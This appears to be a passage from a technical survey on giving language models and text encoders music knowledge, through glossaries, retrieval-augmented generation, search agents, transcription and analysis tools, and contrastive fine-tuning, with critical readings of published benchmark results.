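Listeners remain the best check on generated music. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend hiding which system made each clip, randomising the order and having several people rate each one. Developers who trained their generator to score well with an automatic judge should play listeners the same clips the judge scored.

When a leaderboard is misleading, developers can build a small test of their own from real requests, each paired with the recordings it should return. About 500 requests are enough for a first choice between encoders. If two encoders find the right recording for around 20% of requests, a gap of 5 percentage points or more between them is probably real, by the same calculation as for quiz scores. Developers should also check results for individual genres, since an average can hide failures on rare ones.

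## Supplying the missing knowledge when the model is used

Once a test has shown what knowledge a model lacks, the cheapest fix is to include text containing that knowledge in each request. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it also works for models that a company rents and cannot train.

### Definitions in the prompt

A glossary suits a small, fixed vocabulary. If a music service has 200 tags and writes 25 tokens about each, the glossary takes 5,000 tokens, which today's generative models can easily read with every request. One line can define "garage" in this catalogue as a kind of electronic dance music. A glossary can also hold conventions that a model would never learn from general training, such as a company's decision to file drill under hip hop. For text encoders, the equivalent is to embed each tag together with its definition, which raised the triplet scores of all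 six encoders that Vasilakis and colleagues tested.

Definitions do little to help a model that knows the terms but can't apply them. *Teaching LLMs Music Theory with In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on exam questions, with the music written in four text formats. Without guidance in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 100% on terminology and history in every format. On rests and rhythms it scored 0% in three formats and 10% in the fourth, and on chords 0% in three and 45% in the fourth. Claude scored 0% on chords in all four. The leading models of 2026 do far better on short passages of notes, but a small model with this problem needs worked examples in the prompt or a program to work out the answers.

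### How retrieval works

A glossary of a few hundred entries fits in a prompt, but an encyclopaedia of artists doesn't. Retrieval-augmented generation gets round this by having a program pick out the few passages that a question needs. The fullest test of it on music questions is *MUST-RAG*, by Daeyong Kwon, SeungHeon Doh and Juhan Nam at KAIST, a South Korean university. Their system works as follows:

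1. Collect the documents. The team started from Wikipedia pages on artists, genres, instruments, history, technology, theory and forms, and followed the links to reach about 31,000 pages. They call the collection MusWikiDB.
2. Split the pages into passages of up to 128 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlap by 10%, so that a cut is less likely to break a fact in two. This gave 629,200 passages.
3. Build an index, which records either the words that each passage contains or an embedding of the passage.
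4. When a question arrives, score every passage against it and rank them.
5. Put the top eight passages, about 1,000 tokens in all, into the prompt with the question.
6. Let the generative model write its answer from the question and the passages.

For step 4 the team chose BM25, the word-matching formula that also served as the baseline in Kim's aerospace test. In a common variant, a word's weight is

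w = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that, in MusWikiDB, a surname occurs in 6 passages and "album" in 100,000 (both counts are invented). The surname gets a weight of 11.5 and "album" gets 1.8, so a match on the surname counts for about six matches on "album". BM25 also allows for the length of the passage and for how often the word occurs in it.

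Retrieval can supply any fact that someone has written down, including facts newer than the model. For example, covering an album released this morning takes one new passage in the collection the system searches.

### What retrieval added on music questions

The team tested the system on ArtistMus, a set of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o wrote and the team checked, with two questions about each of 500 artists. A factual question might ask for the singer Robyn's vocal range, and a contextual one how her approach changed while writing the album *Honey*. The team also used 400 questions from TrustMus, the test that other researchers had built from the Grove dictionary of music.

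The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing gives 25%.

| Model | ArtistMus, factual | ArtistMus, contextual | TrustMus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 85.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on questions and answers | 40.0 | 79.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama with retrieval | 82.0 | 88.8 | 40.8 |
| Llama with retrieval, fine-tuned to use passages | 82.4 | 92.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o, no retrieval | 67.4 | 93.0 | 53.0 |

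Retrieval more than doubled Llama's score on facts, putting it 14.6 points above GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning on 8,000 questions and answers from the same database raised the factual score by one point and lowered the other two scores. Even on artists that appeared in the fine-tuning data, the factual score rose only from 40.0% to 41.2%.

The 43-point gain overstates the benefit of retrieval, because GPT-4o wrote the ArtistMus questions from MusWikiDB, the same database that the system searches. The index therefore contains the answer to every question, often in much the same words as the question. Llama scored 97.8% when the team skipped the search and gave it the source passage for each question. A music service cannot be sure that its documents contain the answers to its users' questions.

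The contextual scores are weak evidence about retrieval. Llama got 85.2% of these questions right without any passage, although the question about Robyn ends with the words "according to the text". In a later run, a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters scored 75.0% on the contextual questions and 29.6% on the factual ones. A model that knows so little about these artists can evidently still pick the most plausible of the four options, so the contextual questions mostly measure guessing. They need harder wrong options, like those Zang and colleagues chose for MuChoMusic.

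TrustMus is the fairer test, because its questions come from a source the system doesn't search. Retrieval raised Llama's score on it by 5 points, but GPT-4o without retrieval still scored 12 points higher. Most of the gain came from questions on instruments and technology, where Llama's score rose from 24% to 40%. Its score rose by 3 points on genres, forms and theory and by 4 on culture and history, and fell from 36% to 33% on people. With 100 questions in each area, only the 16-point rise on instruments and technology is clearly more than chance.

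Retrieval did not help with questions about people, even though MusWikiDB covers many artists. One sample question is when Adolph Martin Schlesinger founded a music-publishing house (April 1810). Either Wikipedia's music pages lack many details of this kind or the retriever failed to find them. Giving the model the right passages for TrustMus, as the team did for ArtistMus, would show which.

In a follow-up, Kwon, Doh and Nam (2025), in *ArtistMus*, enlarged the database to 144,000 pages and 3.2 million passages. Llama's TrustMus score with retrieval stayed at 41%, so more Wikipedia did not fill the gap. On ArtistMus facts, retrieval helped models of every size:

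| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval and reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3 1B | 29.6 | 62.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 85.4 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4 | 86.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 93.0 | 95.4 |

A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each of the top passages and reorders them. It is too slow to run on the whole database, but it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by almost 7 points.

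With retrieval, a model of 0.6 billion parameters beat GPT-4o without retrieval. But the model still has to be able to use the passages it retrieves. When Kwon and colleagues gave the same passages to ChatMusician, it again often failed to follow the instructions. Its factual score rose only from 26.8% to 32.4%, and its contextual score fell from 72.2% to 39.4%.

Having a database mattered more than having one devoted to music. Accuracy dropped by about 6 points when the team searched a general Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages instead of the music-only database. A company can therefore start with whatever encyclopaedia it has and add its own documents later.

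### When the right passage never arrives

A retriever that misinterprets the question gives the generative model the wrong passages. *MUST-RAG* measured how often this happens by changing only the retriever. It tested BM25, CLAP, and Contriever, which is a general-purpose text encoder for search. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B on ArtistMus with 128-token passages.

| Retriever | Factual | Contextual | Estimated delivery rate |
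|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 85.2 | 0% |
| CLAP | 41.8 | 84.0 | 5% |
| Contriever | 58.2 | 86.6 | 33% |
| BM25 | 82.2 | 89.0 | 73% |
| The right passage, supplied by hand | 97.8 | 97.0 | 100% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the factual scores. If a is the score with a retriever, g the score with none and c the score with the right passage, the share of questions for which the retriever delivered that passage is about

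r = (a − g) / (c − g).

For BM25 this is (82.2 − 39.0) / (97.8 − 39.0) = 73%. The formula assumes that wrong passages neither help nor distract the model, which is only roughly true.

CLAP was the only one of the three retrievers trained on music, and it was nearly useless here. Its text encoder learned from captions of recordings, and the team had to raise its length limit without further training so that it could take whole passages. The result reflects the mismatch between captions and encyclopaedia text more than CLAP's musical knowledge, but it suggests that training on the right subject is not enough reason to choose a retriever.

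The team attributes BM25's lead to the artist and album names in the questions. An exact match on a rare name is strong evidence that a passage is the right one, and BM25 can match a name without any prior information about it. For example, MusWikiDB has a passage about singeli, a Tanzanian genre. An encoder that never learned the word might give the passage a vector far from the question's, but BM25 finds the passages that contain "singeli". BM25 fails when a listener asks for fast Tanzanian dance music and the passage uses other words.

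Longer passages lower the text encoder's score much more than BM25's. In the follow-up, Contriever scored 80.8% with 128-token passages, 69.2% with 256 and 54.6% with 512, while BM25 stayed between 81% and 85%. One vector represents the whole passage, so a single name counts for less as the passage grows. *Latent Terms* (2026) found that encoders can hold distinctions that comparing single vectors doesn't use, and that a different scoring method recovers some of them. Contriever's 128-token score rose from 58.2% in the first paper to 80.8% in the second, even though a database five times as large should have made the search harder, so the team probably changed something else as well.

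BM25 doesn't outperform encoders in every field. *As We May Search* (2026) compared it with an encoder on four collections using nDCG@10, a score that is higher when the right passage ranks nearer the top of the first ten results. BM25 scored 0.263 on financial questions, and the encoder scored 0.545. The gap was smaller on scientific claims, where BM25 scored 0.544 and the encoder 0.640. Music questions without names, such as a request for songs about leaving home, are probably more like the financial ones.

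Because the two methods fail on different questions, many systems combine them. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) does so for physics papers, where encoders can misplace rare acronyms and new terms and word matching misses paraphrases. The usual method, reciprocal rank fusion, scores each passage by its position in both lists:

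score = 1 / (60 + rank by BM25) + 1 / (60 + rank by encoder)

The formula can also rank a good passage too low. If the encoder ranks the right passage first and BM25 doesn't list it, the passage scores 1/61 = 0.0164. A mediocre passage in 50th place on both lists scores 2/110 = 0.0182, so it ranks higher. In *As We May Search*, combining the lists raised the score on scientific claims slightly, from 0.640 to 0.651, but lowered it on financial questions from 0.545 to 0.512. A developer should therefore compare all three methods on real questions before choosing one.

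Another remedy is to have the generative model rewrite the question in the database's vocabulary. The model may well recognise a didgeridoo from a listener's description, even if the encoder doesn't. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) has a model suggest extra search terms, then looks each one up in the index before searching. It drops terms that no passage contains and terms too common to narrow the search. If none of the suggested terms occur, the database probably doesn't cover the subject. If the encoder itself is the problem, the developer can train it further instead.

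### Models that write their own searches

In MUST-RAG, a program searched once, using the user's question as the query. Many current models decide when to search, write the queries, read the results and search again if needed. This helps with questions that take several steps, such as which label released the first album by the drummer's previous band, but the result then depends on whether the model can write a good query.

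*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) gave two small models a web search tool and tested them on French trivia. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 47% to 79%, but Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 51% to 63%. The same Llama model gained 43 points on ArtistMus, where it didn't have to write the query. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but part of Llama's problem was likely with searching. The paper suggests that Qwen gained more because it was trained to use tools.

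Knowledge of the field still matters when the model can search. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. Its developers nonetheless trained their model on a broad range of facts, partly because domain knowledge helps it write useful queries. A model whose training data lacked the term "singeli" may not search for it.

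*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions whose answers change over time. Search raised GPT-5.4's score from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. Among the open models, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 16.7% to 40.3%, while Gemma 4 31B gained only 2.1 points. GPT-5.4 did much worse with outside search tools than with its built-in search, so developers need to run the test again if they switch search providers.

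When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed, the cause was more often in how they used the results than in the search. To find this out, Hu and colleagues traced each wrong answer as follows:

1. Check whether the search results contained the information needed for the answer.
2. If they didn't, check whether the model's queries had asked for it.
3. Run the model again with only the right pages. If it still fails, it can't interpret them.
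4. If it succeeds, run it once more with the right pages and all the others. If it now fails, the other pages distracted it.

Distraction was the most common failure. In one example, an older page lists Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea as tied for the most Album of the Year awards with four each, which was true until early 2024. A newer page lists Taylor Swift in the lead, but only among performing artists. Choosing her page because it is newer or because she is more famous would give the wrong answer. Many facts about music change over time, as bands change members and chart records fall. A curated database with dated entries should cause less of this trouble than the open web.

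Developers should also test the model with search turned off, to see how many questions it can answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this on four benchmarks meant for searching models and found that the models could answer many of the questions without searching. A high score on questions about famous artists may therefore not be due to the search, and questions about recent releases and obscure acts are a better test of it. *Search From the Start* (2026) trains a model during pretraining to search when its own knowledge runs out, but that changes the model's weights.

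### Tools that transcribe and calculate

A system can't identify the chord in the eighth bar of a recording by retrieving text if nobody has written about that recording. It needs a program that turns the recording into notes, or one that analyses the notes.

The piano test by Bradshaw and colleagues shows how much transcription can help. A program transcribed the test's recordings into notes written as text. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 66.8% from the recordings and 90.0% from the notes. Inkling, an open-weight model, rose from 46.8% to 66.4%. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, also open-weight, scored 48.4% from the recordings and 45.6% from the notes, so transcription doesn't help a model that can't reason about notes. A working system would probably gain less, because the person who selected the questions favoured passages with clean piano sound and reliable transcriptions.

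Zhao and colleagues built transcription into a system called MuseAgent, in which a language model decides which programs to run. For a question about a piano performance, one program detects when each note starts and how long it lasts. Another fetches the written score from a library and matches the detected notes to it, allowing for expressive timing and repeated or skipped passages. The language model then reads a report on each bar, which gives the numbers of matched, missing and extra notes, along with ratings for speed and steadiness. For example, the report on one bar lists a D as played and a B as missing.

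MuseAgent with GPT-4.1 answered 79.1% of the audio questions correctly. GPT-4o, which listened to the recordings directly, scored 55.9%, and the other audio models scored between 50% and 54%. Guessing would score 50%, because all the questions are true-or-false statements such as "Measure 8 has no missing notes".

The 23-point gap overstates the value of transcription alone. Detecting a missing note in a recording requires knowing what the composer wrote, and the models given only audio seem to have had no score. MuseAgent's report also nearly gives the answer, since it counts the missing notes. The comparison therefore shows the combined value of transcription, a reference score and a ready-made analysis. That combination would work well in a piano-teaching app, but it wouldn't help with a recording whose score is not in the library.

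Theory scores didn't predict which language models would make the best use of the reports. GLM-4-FlashX had the lowest score of the 12 models on Zhao and colleagues' theory questions, 60.3%, but scored 77.2% on the audio questions when used in MuseAgent. GPT-4.1 nano scored 73.3% on theory and 63.9% on the audio questions in MuseAgent.

The results for images of sheet music are easier to interpret, because the same model was tested with and without the tool. GPT-4.1 scored 66.1% when given the image of the page and 74.1% when a program first converted the page to ABC notation, one bar at a time. The program made far fewer conversion errors than any of the vision models the team compared it with.

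Software can also do the analysis. *CSyMR* gave GPT-4.1 mini access to 16 functions, built on the music21 library, that can estimate the key of a passage or label its chords. The test has 126 multiple-choice questions about written scores, 85 from the Reddit forum r/musictheory and 41 from college exams.

In one exam question, the music moves from D minor to A minor, and the model has to name the role that a chord in bar 10 plays in each key. Reasoning step by step without tools, the model misread the notes of the chord and chose the wrong answer. With the tools, it first ran a chord analysis in C major and found that the key was wrong. It then ran the key estimator bar by bar, which gave D minor in bar 10 and A minor in bar 14. After two more chord analyses, it identified the chord as D minor, the home chord (i) in D minor and the fourth chord (iv) in A minor.

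The model scored 66.67% overall with the tools. The best result without them was 61.90%, from step-by-step reasoning with solved examples in the prompt. The difference is six questions, less than one standard error if the runs are independent, so it could be chance. The results by category are more informative, although the numbers are small. Adding music21 to the same step-by-step controller raised the number of right answers from 21 to 24 out of 31 on harmony and from 13 to 19 out of 26 on editing tasks such as transposition, but lowered it from 9 to 5 out of 14 on genre and style. One of the genre and style questions asks whether an unusual rhythm still counts as a waltz, which chord analysis can't determine.

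Using a larger model might have helped about as much as adding tools. *CSyMR* reports that GPT-4.1 reached 69.41% by reasoning step by step. No whole number of correct answers out of 126 gives that percentage, but 59 of the 85 Reddit questions does. GPT-4.1 mini got 53 of those 85 right by reasoning alone and 62 with the tools, three more than the full-size model got without them. Before building tools, a team should try the strongest model it can afford on the plain notes.

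Each tool also adds text for the model to read, and too much of it can lower the model's accuracy. In *AuTAgent*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio, a 7-billion-parameter model that listens to recordings, the combined output of six programs that recognise speech, emotion, chords, tempo, pitch and types of sound. The model's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 40.9% on a general audio test and from 49.4% to 35.6% on the music questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same music questions fell from 56.6% to 46.1%.

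The right tool can still rescue a question. Asked which chord starts 10.14 seconds into a recording, Qwen2-Audio guessed G major, while the chord program correctly reported A♯ major. Tong and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to choose the tools and left the answering model unchanged. During training, the chooser earned

reward = (1 if the answer with tools is right, otherwise 0) − (1 if the answer without tools is right, otherwise 0).

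The trained chooser gains a point only when the tools correct a mistake, and loses one when they spoil a right answer. With it, the music scores rose to 53.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 61.8% for GPT-4o. On roughly 330 music questions, these gains of 4 and 5 percentage points are little more than one standard error, while the losses from using every tool are about three standard errors. The evidence that using every tool does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that a trained chooser helps. A developer with two or three tools can avoid much of that harm with a simple rule, such as running the chord program only when the question mentions chords.

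## Retraining a text encoder on examples from the field

Adding definitions and improving search do not change the text encoder. If the encoder still represents a field's texts poorly, a developer can retrain it by contrastive fine-tuning. A few thousand examples and one graphics card are often enough, but the training can damage the encoder's existing abilities.

### The procedure

1. Collect matching pairs, such as a listener's request and the description of a song that suits it. If users have left no such pairs, a generative model can write a question for each passage.
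2. Choose non-matches. The other pairs in the same training batch supply easy ones for free. Hard non-matches resemble the match but are wrong, like an old-time fiddle tune for a bluegrass request.
3. Train the encoder on a loss that falls as matches move closer together than non-matches.
4. Embed the whole collection again, because vectors from the old and new encoders are not comparable.
5. Compare the new encoder with the released one on unseen examples from the field, and also on any other task it has to do.

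Developers mostly use one of two losses. The triplet loss uses the same three roles as the triplet test:

L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

Here a, p and n are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative, and d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The loss is 0 once the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is by at least the margin m.

For example, the anchor could be a record for "Horizon Technologies Limited" on King Street in London. The positive is the same record with "Ltd" and "St", and the negative is a firm of the same name in Manchester. Say the encoder gives similarities of 0.90 and 0.85, and the margin is 0.30 (all invented figures). The distances are 0.10 and 0.15, so

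L = max(0.10 − 0.15 + 0.30, 0) = 0.25.

The triplet test would count this as correct, but the loss still pushes the two firms apart. If training moves the similarities to 0.92 and 0.55, the sum is 0.08 − 0.45 + 0.30 = −0.07. The loss is then 0, so this triplet stops changing the encoder.

The InfoNCE loss compares the match with many non-matches at once. It is the same loss given earlier for two-tower systems, with a query in place of the recording and passages in place of the captions. The constant τ is called the temperature.

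Hard non-matches matter because easy ones leave the encoder little to learn. In an invented batch with τ = 0.1, a match with a similarity of 0.8 and 15 non-matches with 0.2 each give a loss of 0.04. Replacing one of the 15 with a hard non-match at 0.75 raises the loss to 0.50.

### Gains from small training sets

The Horizon example comes from Narayana, Srivardhani and Konda (2026), in *Domain-Specific Text Embedding Models for Entity Resolution*. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same company or person. The team invented 613 records, made ten triplets from each, and trained two general-purpose encoders with the triplet loss. They tested both on 2,000 triplets made from 200 other records. A triplet passed if the anchor was more similar to the positive than to the negative by at least a set gap. The table gives the percentage that passed.

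| Encoder | Gap of 0.10 | Gap of 0.20 | Gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, as released | 60.85 | 41.85 | 15.25 |
| BGE, fine-tuned | 98.60 | 96.85 | 92.70 |
| MiniLM, as released | 64.25 | 49.35 | 37.85 |
| MiniLM, fine-tuned | 93.10 | 88.95 | 83.10 |

A search user would notice less improvement than the rise from 15.25% to 92.70% suggests. The triplet loss rewards wide gaps, so scores on a test of wide gaps were bound to improve. For search, the match only has to rank first. The paper doesn't report how often it did, but says the released encoders generally ranked matches correctly. Wide gaps are useful when a program uses a fixed threshold to decide whether to merge two records.

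The test records also came from the same templates as the training records and were altered in the same ways, so real customer data would probably be harder. The team did not try a simple program that expands abbreviations and compares addresses, though such a program would handle the published examples.

Still, this is a good use of fine-tuning, because the encoders needed to learn a convention, that a different address means a different entity. The released encoders were not exactly wrong to treat two firms with the same name as similar, since the texts are similar. Music catalogues have conventions too, such as whether a live version counts as the same song, and no encoder can learn a company's own rule from general text.

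Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026), in *chATLAS*, built a search assistant for the internal documents of ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN with about 6,000 members. Physicists there give special meanings to "track", "cluster", "tag" and "trigger", much as musicians do to "key" and "bridge", so the team trained an encoder to learn this vocabulary. They started from all-mpnet-base-v2, which had done best on bare music labels among the six encoders in the 2024 triplet study.

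The team took 4,000 question-and-answer pairs from each of three sources: an old wiki, newer documentation pages and a help forum. The forum pairs were real questions with the answers that members had accepted, and a language model wrote the others. Fine-tuning on one source also improved search on the other two, and training on all three gave the most consistent results. The improvement on other sources is the more convincing evidence. Because the team split the data by question, a test question could come from a page that had also supplied a training question. That overlap could inflate gains on the training source, but it can't explain gains on a source the encoder hadn't trained on.

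Most of the benefit came from the first few thousand pairs, and gains shrank beyond about 10,000. Neither newer general-purpose encoders nor PhysBERT, an encoder trained on public physics papers, consistently beat the fine-tuned one. Training on the general subject was not enough, evidently because physicists' internal notes differ too much from their papers.

However, on the wiki, the hardest source, the released encoder outperformed the fine-tuned one when its passages came with added context. A language model read each passage along with its page and wrote a short description of the context, which the team embedded together with the passage. Combining these descriptions with fine-tuning raised the share of questions with the right document in first place by more than 140% over the starting point. A developer should try adding context before training, and then measure what training adds.

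Retraining an encoder on only about a thousand examples can help. Alàs, Palacín and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Cross-Project Knowledge for Transforming Water Governance and Climate Resilience*, had Gemini write 1,064 question-and-passage examples about water governance and 846 about climate adaptation, keeping only those supported by exact quotations. They made a separate encoder for each field using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes an encoder's weights and trains small matrices added to them.

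The team reports a 26.7% relative gain in mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first right answer. The paper doesn't give the underlying scores, which could have risen from 0.30 to 0.38 or from 0.75 to 0.95, for example. The team credits the gain to the whole system in the abstract but to the fine-tuned encoder in the results section.

### Losses outside the training task

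Chen and Wu (2026), in *Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization*, compared the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding model with a version fine-tuned to find the right "skill card", a written description of something an AI agent can do. Fine-tuning raised nDCG@10 (here multiplied by 100) on that task from 52.24 to 66.21. However, it lowered the average on 15 general search tasks from the MTEB benchmark, including question answering, fact checking and financial search, from 49.90 to 45.42.

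Chen and Wu also proposed a repair that leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. A reranker scores ten retrieved documents for each query, and the system uses those scores to learn one small vector per task, which it adds to every query embedding. With this vector, the specialised encoder's general average rose to 53.42, above the released encoder's 49.90. They conclude that the method resolves the forgetting.

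In the reported results, the repair closed little of the gap between the specialised encoder and the released one. It also raised the released encoder's average by 7.12 points, to about 57.0, so the specialised encoder still trailed by about 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 before. The method is useful because it works on commercial encoders whose weights users can't change.

The loss matters most to a company that relies on one encoder for several tasks. A music service that uses its retrained encoder only to match requests to songs can ignore a drop in financial search, and it can keep the released encoder for other work.

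Tasks within one field can conflict too. Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, tested this on 113,148 patents for assistive technology, such as wheelchairs and hearing aids. They fine-tuned four encoders with two methods. The first trained on pairs of each patent's abstract and its first legal claim, to improve search. The second, mixed training, added pairs of patents that share a category label and pairs in which one patent cites the other.

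The search test, scored by nDCG@10, was to find the patents that a given patent cites. For classification, the team trained a simple classifier on the embeddings and scored it by F1, which penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

| Encoder | Search, as released | Search, abstract–claim pairs | F1, as released | F1, abstract–claim pairs | F1, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 0.147 | 0.157 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 76.6 |
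| EmbeddingGemma 300M | 0.099 | 0.099 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.167 | 0.172 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 81.7 |
| patembed-base (trained on patents) | 0.170 | 0.179 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 79.6 |

Training on abstract–claim pairs improved search for three of the four encoders and worsened classification for the same three. The loss is probably the cause, because it treats every other patent in the batch as a non-match and so pushes a wheelchair patent away from other wheelchair patents as well as from hearing-aid patents. This makes individual patents easier to tell apart but weakens the grouping that a classifier needs.

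Mixed training raised classification scores for all four encoders. The gain is less impressive because the training pairs and the test used category labels from the same scheme, though the test patents were new. The effect of mixed training on Qwen3's search performance is unclear. The released encoder scored 0.167, while the paper reports 0.172 after mixed training in one table and an average of 0.153 over three runs in another.

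EmbeddingGemma's results may have stayed flat because of the training settings. In a separate run with smaller batches and half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), it reached 0.154 on search. A developer who sees no gain should try other settings before concluding that an encoder can't learn the field.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also tested the encoders on DAPFAM, a patent collection covering many technologies. They report that five of the eight fine-tuned encoders did worse there than the released versions. They also repeated the training with three random seeds for two of the encoders and found less damage, mainly from mixed training. After training on abstract–claim pairs, patembed-base scored 0.564, against 0.565 as released, and Qwen3 scored 0.567, against 0.558. Mixed training lowered the scores to 0.533 and 0.552.

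Using a larger encoder improved search more than training a small one. Llama-Embed-Nemotron, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.197 on search without fine-tuning, well above the best fine-tuned score in the table. For classification, training a small encoder worked better. The small Qwen3 encoder reached 81.7 after mixed training, while the best encoder without fine-tuning, with 8 billion parameters, scored 77.5.

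### Teaching the content before the embeddings

Contrastive fine-tuning mostly rearranges what an encoder already knows. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before Represent*, illustrate this with a search for pain relievers. An encoder that never learned that acetylsalicylic acid is aspirin will miss a passage that uses the chemical name. They therefore start from a generative model and train it in two stages:

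1. The model reads a question followed by a few special tokens, then learns to write the answer. It can use only the special tokens for this, because a mask blocks its view of the question, so it has to compress what matters into them.
2. The vector of the last special token becomes the text's embedding, and the team trains the model further with the InfoNCE loss.

The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, for Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

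| Training | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.52 | 10.78 |
| Ordinary training on answers | 45.98 | 40.71 |
| Training on answers through special tokens | 80.60 | 73.31 |
| Contrastive only | 64.35 | 76.91 |
| Ordinary training on answers, then contrastive | 62.45 | 76.36 |
| Both stages of Learn Before Represent | 89.85 | 88.22 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that a model should acquire the field's knowledge before it learns to make embeddings. Their results support a narrower claim, that the gain came from learning to compress a text into a few tokens. Ordinary training on answers exposed the model to the same content, and the model trained this way wrote slightly better medical answers than the version with special tokens (14.32 against 13.98 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with reference answers). Yet adding this ordinary training before contrastive training slightly lowered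 the search scores.

The full method also used 150,000 more examples than contrastive training alone, but the extra data does not fully explain its advantage. With the total fixed at 100,000 examples, a mix of the two stages still beat either stage by itself.

The method's advantage over published encoders varies by field. In chemistry, the method scored 0.727 and the best published encoder in the comparison scored 0.677. In medicine, the scores were 0.899 and 0.890, and that gain is too small to justify building a new encoder.

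### What music systems have done

In *Harnessing High-Level Song Descriptors towards Natural Language-Based Music Recommendation*, Epure, Meseguer Brocal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an encoder at the streaming service Deezer to match written requests to songs' tags. They started with a version of BERT already trained on web search and trained it further on sentences that a language model had written from tags.

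Their method for hard non-matches deals with a common problem in music. Two other encoders picked out, for each description, the wrong tag lists that looked most similar to it. But some of those would really suit the description, since many songs are "mellow acoustic folk". A slower model that reads the description and the tags together therefore scored both lists:

δ = g(r, T) − g(r, T⁻)

Here r is the description, T the song's own tags, T⁻ the other list and g the slower model's score. The encoder learned to reproduce δ, the gap between the slower model's scores for the two lists, so when both lists suited the description it didn't learn to score them very differently.

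The table shows how often, in percent, the right tag list ranked in the top ten. For the last column, Llama 3 had rewritten the captions as requests.

| Method | Million Song Dataset | MusicCaps | MusicCaps as requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, as released | 4.5 | 24.3 | 16.3 |
| CLAP's text encoder | 3.4 | 36.5 | 27.6 |
| BERT trained on web search | 20.7 | 66.1 | 50.7 |
| The same, then trained on music | 47.9 | 84.8 | 70.1 |
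| Word matching | 30.6 | 89.4 | 77.7 |

Each stage of training helped a great deal, but plain word matching still did best on MusicCaps, where about 41% of the words in the tags also appear in the caption. On the Million Song Dataset, where the overlap is 23%, the trained encoder was clearly better than word matching. But it had trained on captions from that collection, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with their style. MusicCaps was a fairer test, although the slower model had trained on MusicCaps data.

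In *Enriching Music Descriptions with a Finetuned-LLM and Metadata for Text-to-Music Retrieval*, Doh, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained both halves of TTMR++, a two-tower system. They added one kind of training text at a time, which shows what each contributed. The caption columns give recall@10 in percent. The track column gives accuracy on triplets, where guessing scores 0.5, and the artist column gives nDCG@200, where random embeddings score 0.004.

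| Training text | Captions, MusicCaps | Captions, Song Describer | Similar tracks | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 13.6 | 32.7 | 0.570 | 0.010 |
| + captions written by a language model | 27.9 | 35.1 | 0.548 | 0.012 |
| + titles, artists and albums | 28.7 | 38.9 | 0.647 | 0.076 |
| + names of similar artists | 29.2 | 38.3 | 0.669 | 0.187 |

Training on generated captions doubled the MusicCaps score but did not improve results on questions about artists. Those results improved only when the training text contained names, such as text linking Stevie Wonder's "Superstition" to Herbie Hancock. Retraining would not help with artists missing from the training data, so a service that adds new artists every day would still need a search that matches names directly.

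Newer systems don't all retrain the text encoder. *AllMusicCaps* (2026) describes a two-tower system built from all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder Egan and colleagues used. Its developers trained both towers on raw metadata from YouTube and the record database Discogs, then on captions. With a fixed amount of GPU memory, smaller text encoders did better than larger ones because they left room for bigger batches, which contain more non-matches.

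*Live Music Models* (2025) describes MusicCoCa, which also trains the text and audio towers together but adds a small decoder that learns to write captions. The decoder might help with word order because, as Cheng and Lerch point out, an encoder can ignore word order if it never has to reproduce a caption.

Other developers don't retrain the text encoder. *TuneJury* (2026), a model that predicts which of two generated clips listeners will prefer, uses CLAP's text and audio embeddings without further training, so it also misses any distinction that CLAP's text encoder misses. Guinot and colleagues' search system uses an off-the-shelf text encoder and beat CLAP on two collections of song descriptions, even with an audio encoder that had never been trained with text. A team that needs its text encoder for other tasks can use this design to add music search without making the encoder worse at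 those tasks.

### Training for negation and varied wording

Captions used to train music systems almost never contain negation, so the systems have little chance to learn it. Vasilakis and colleagues propose adding it automatically, with a program that negates a tag and inserts it at a random point in a caption, producing texts such as "A rock tune not pop with guitar and bass". This is much cheaper than paying people to write negated captions, and the grammatical errors need not harm search.

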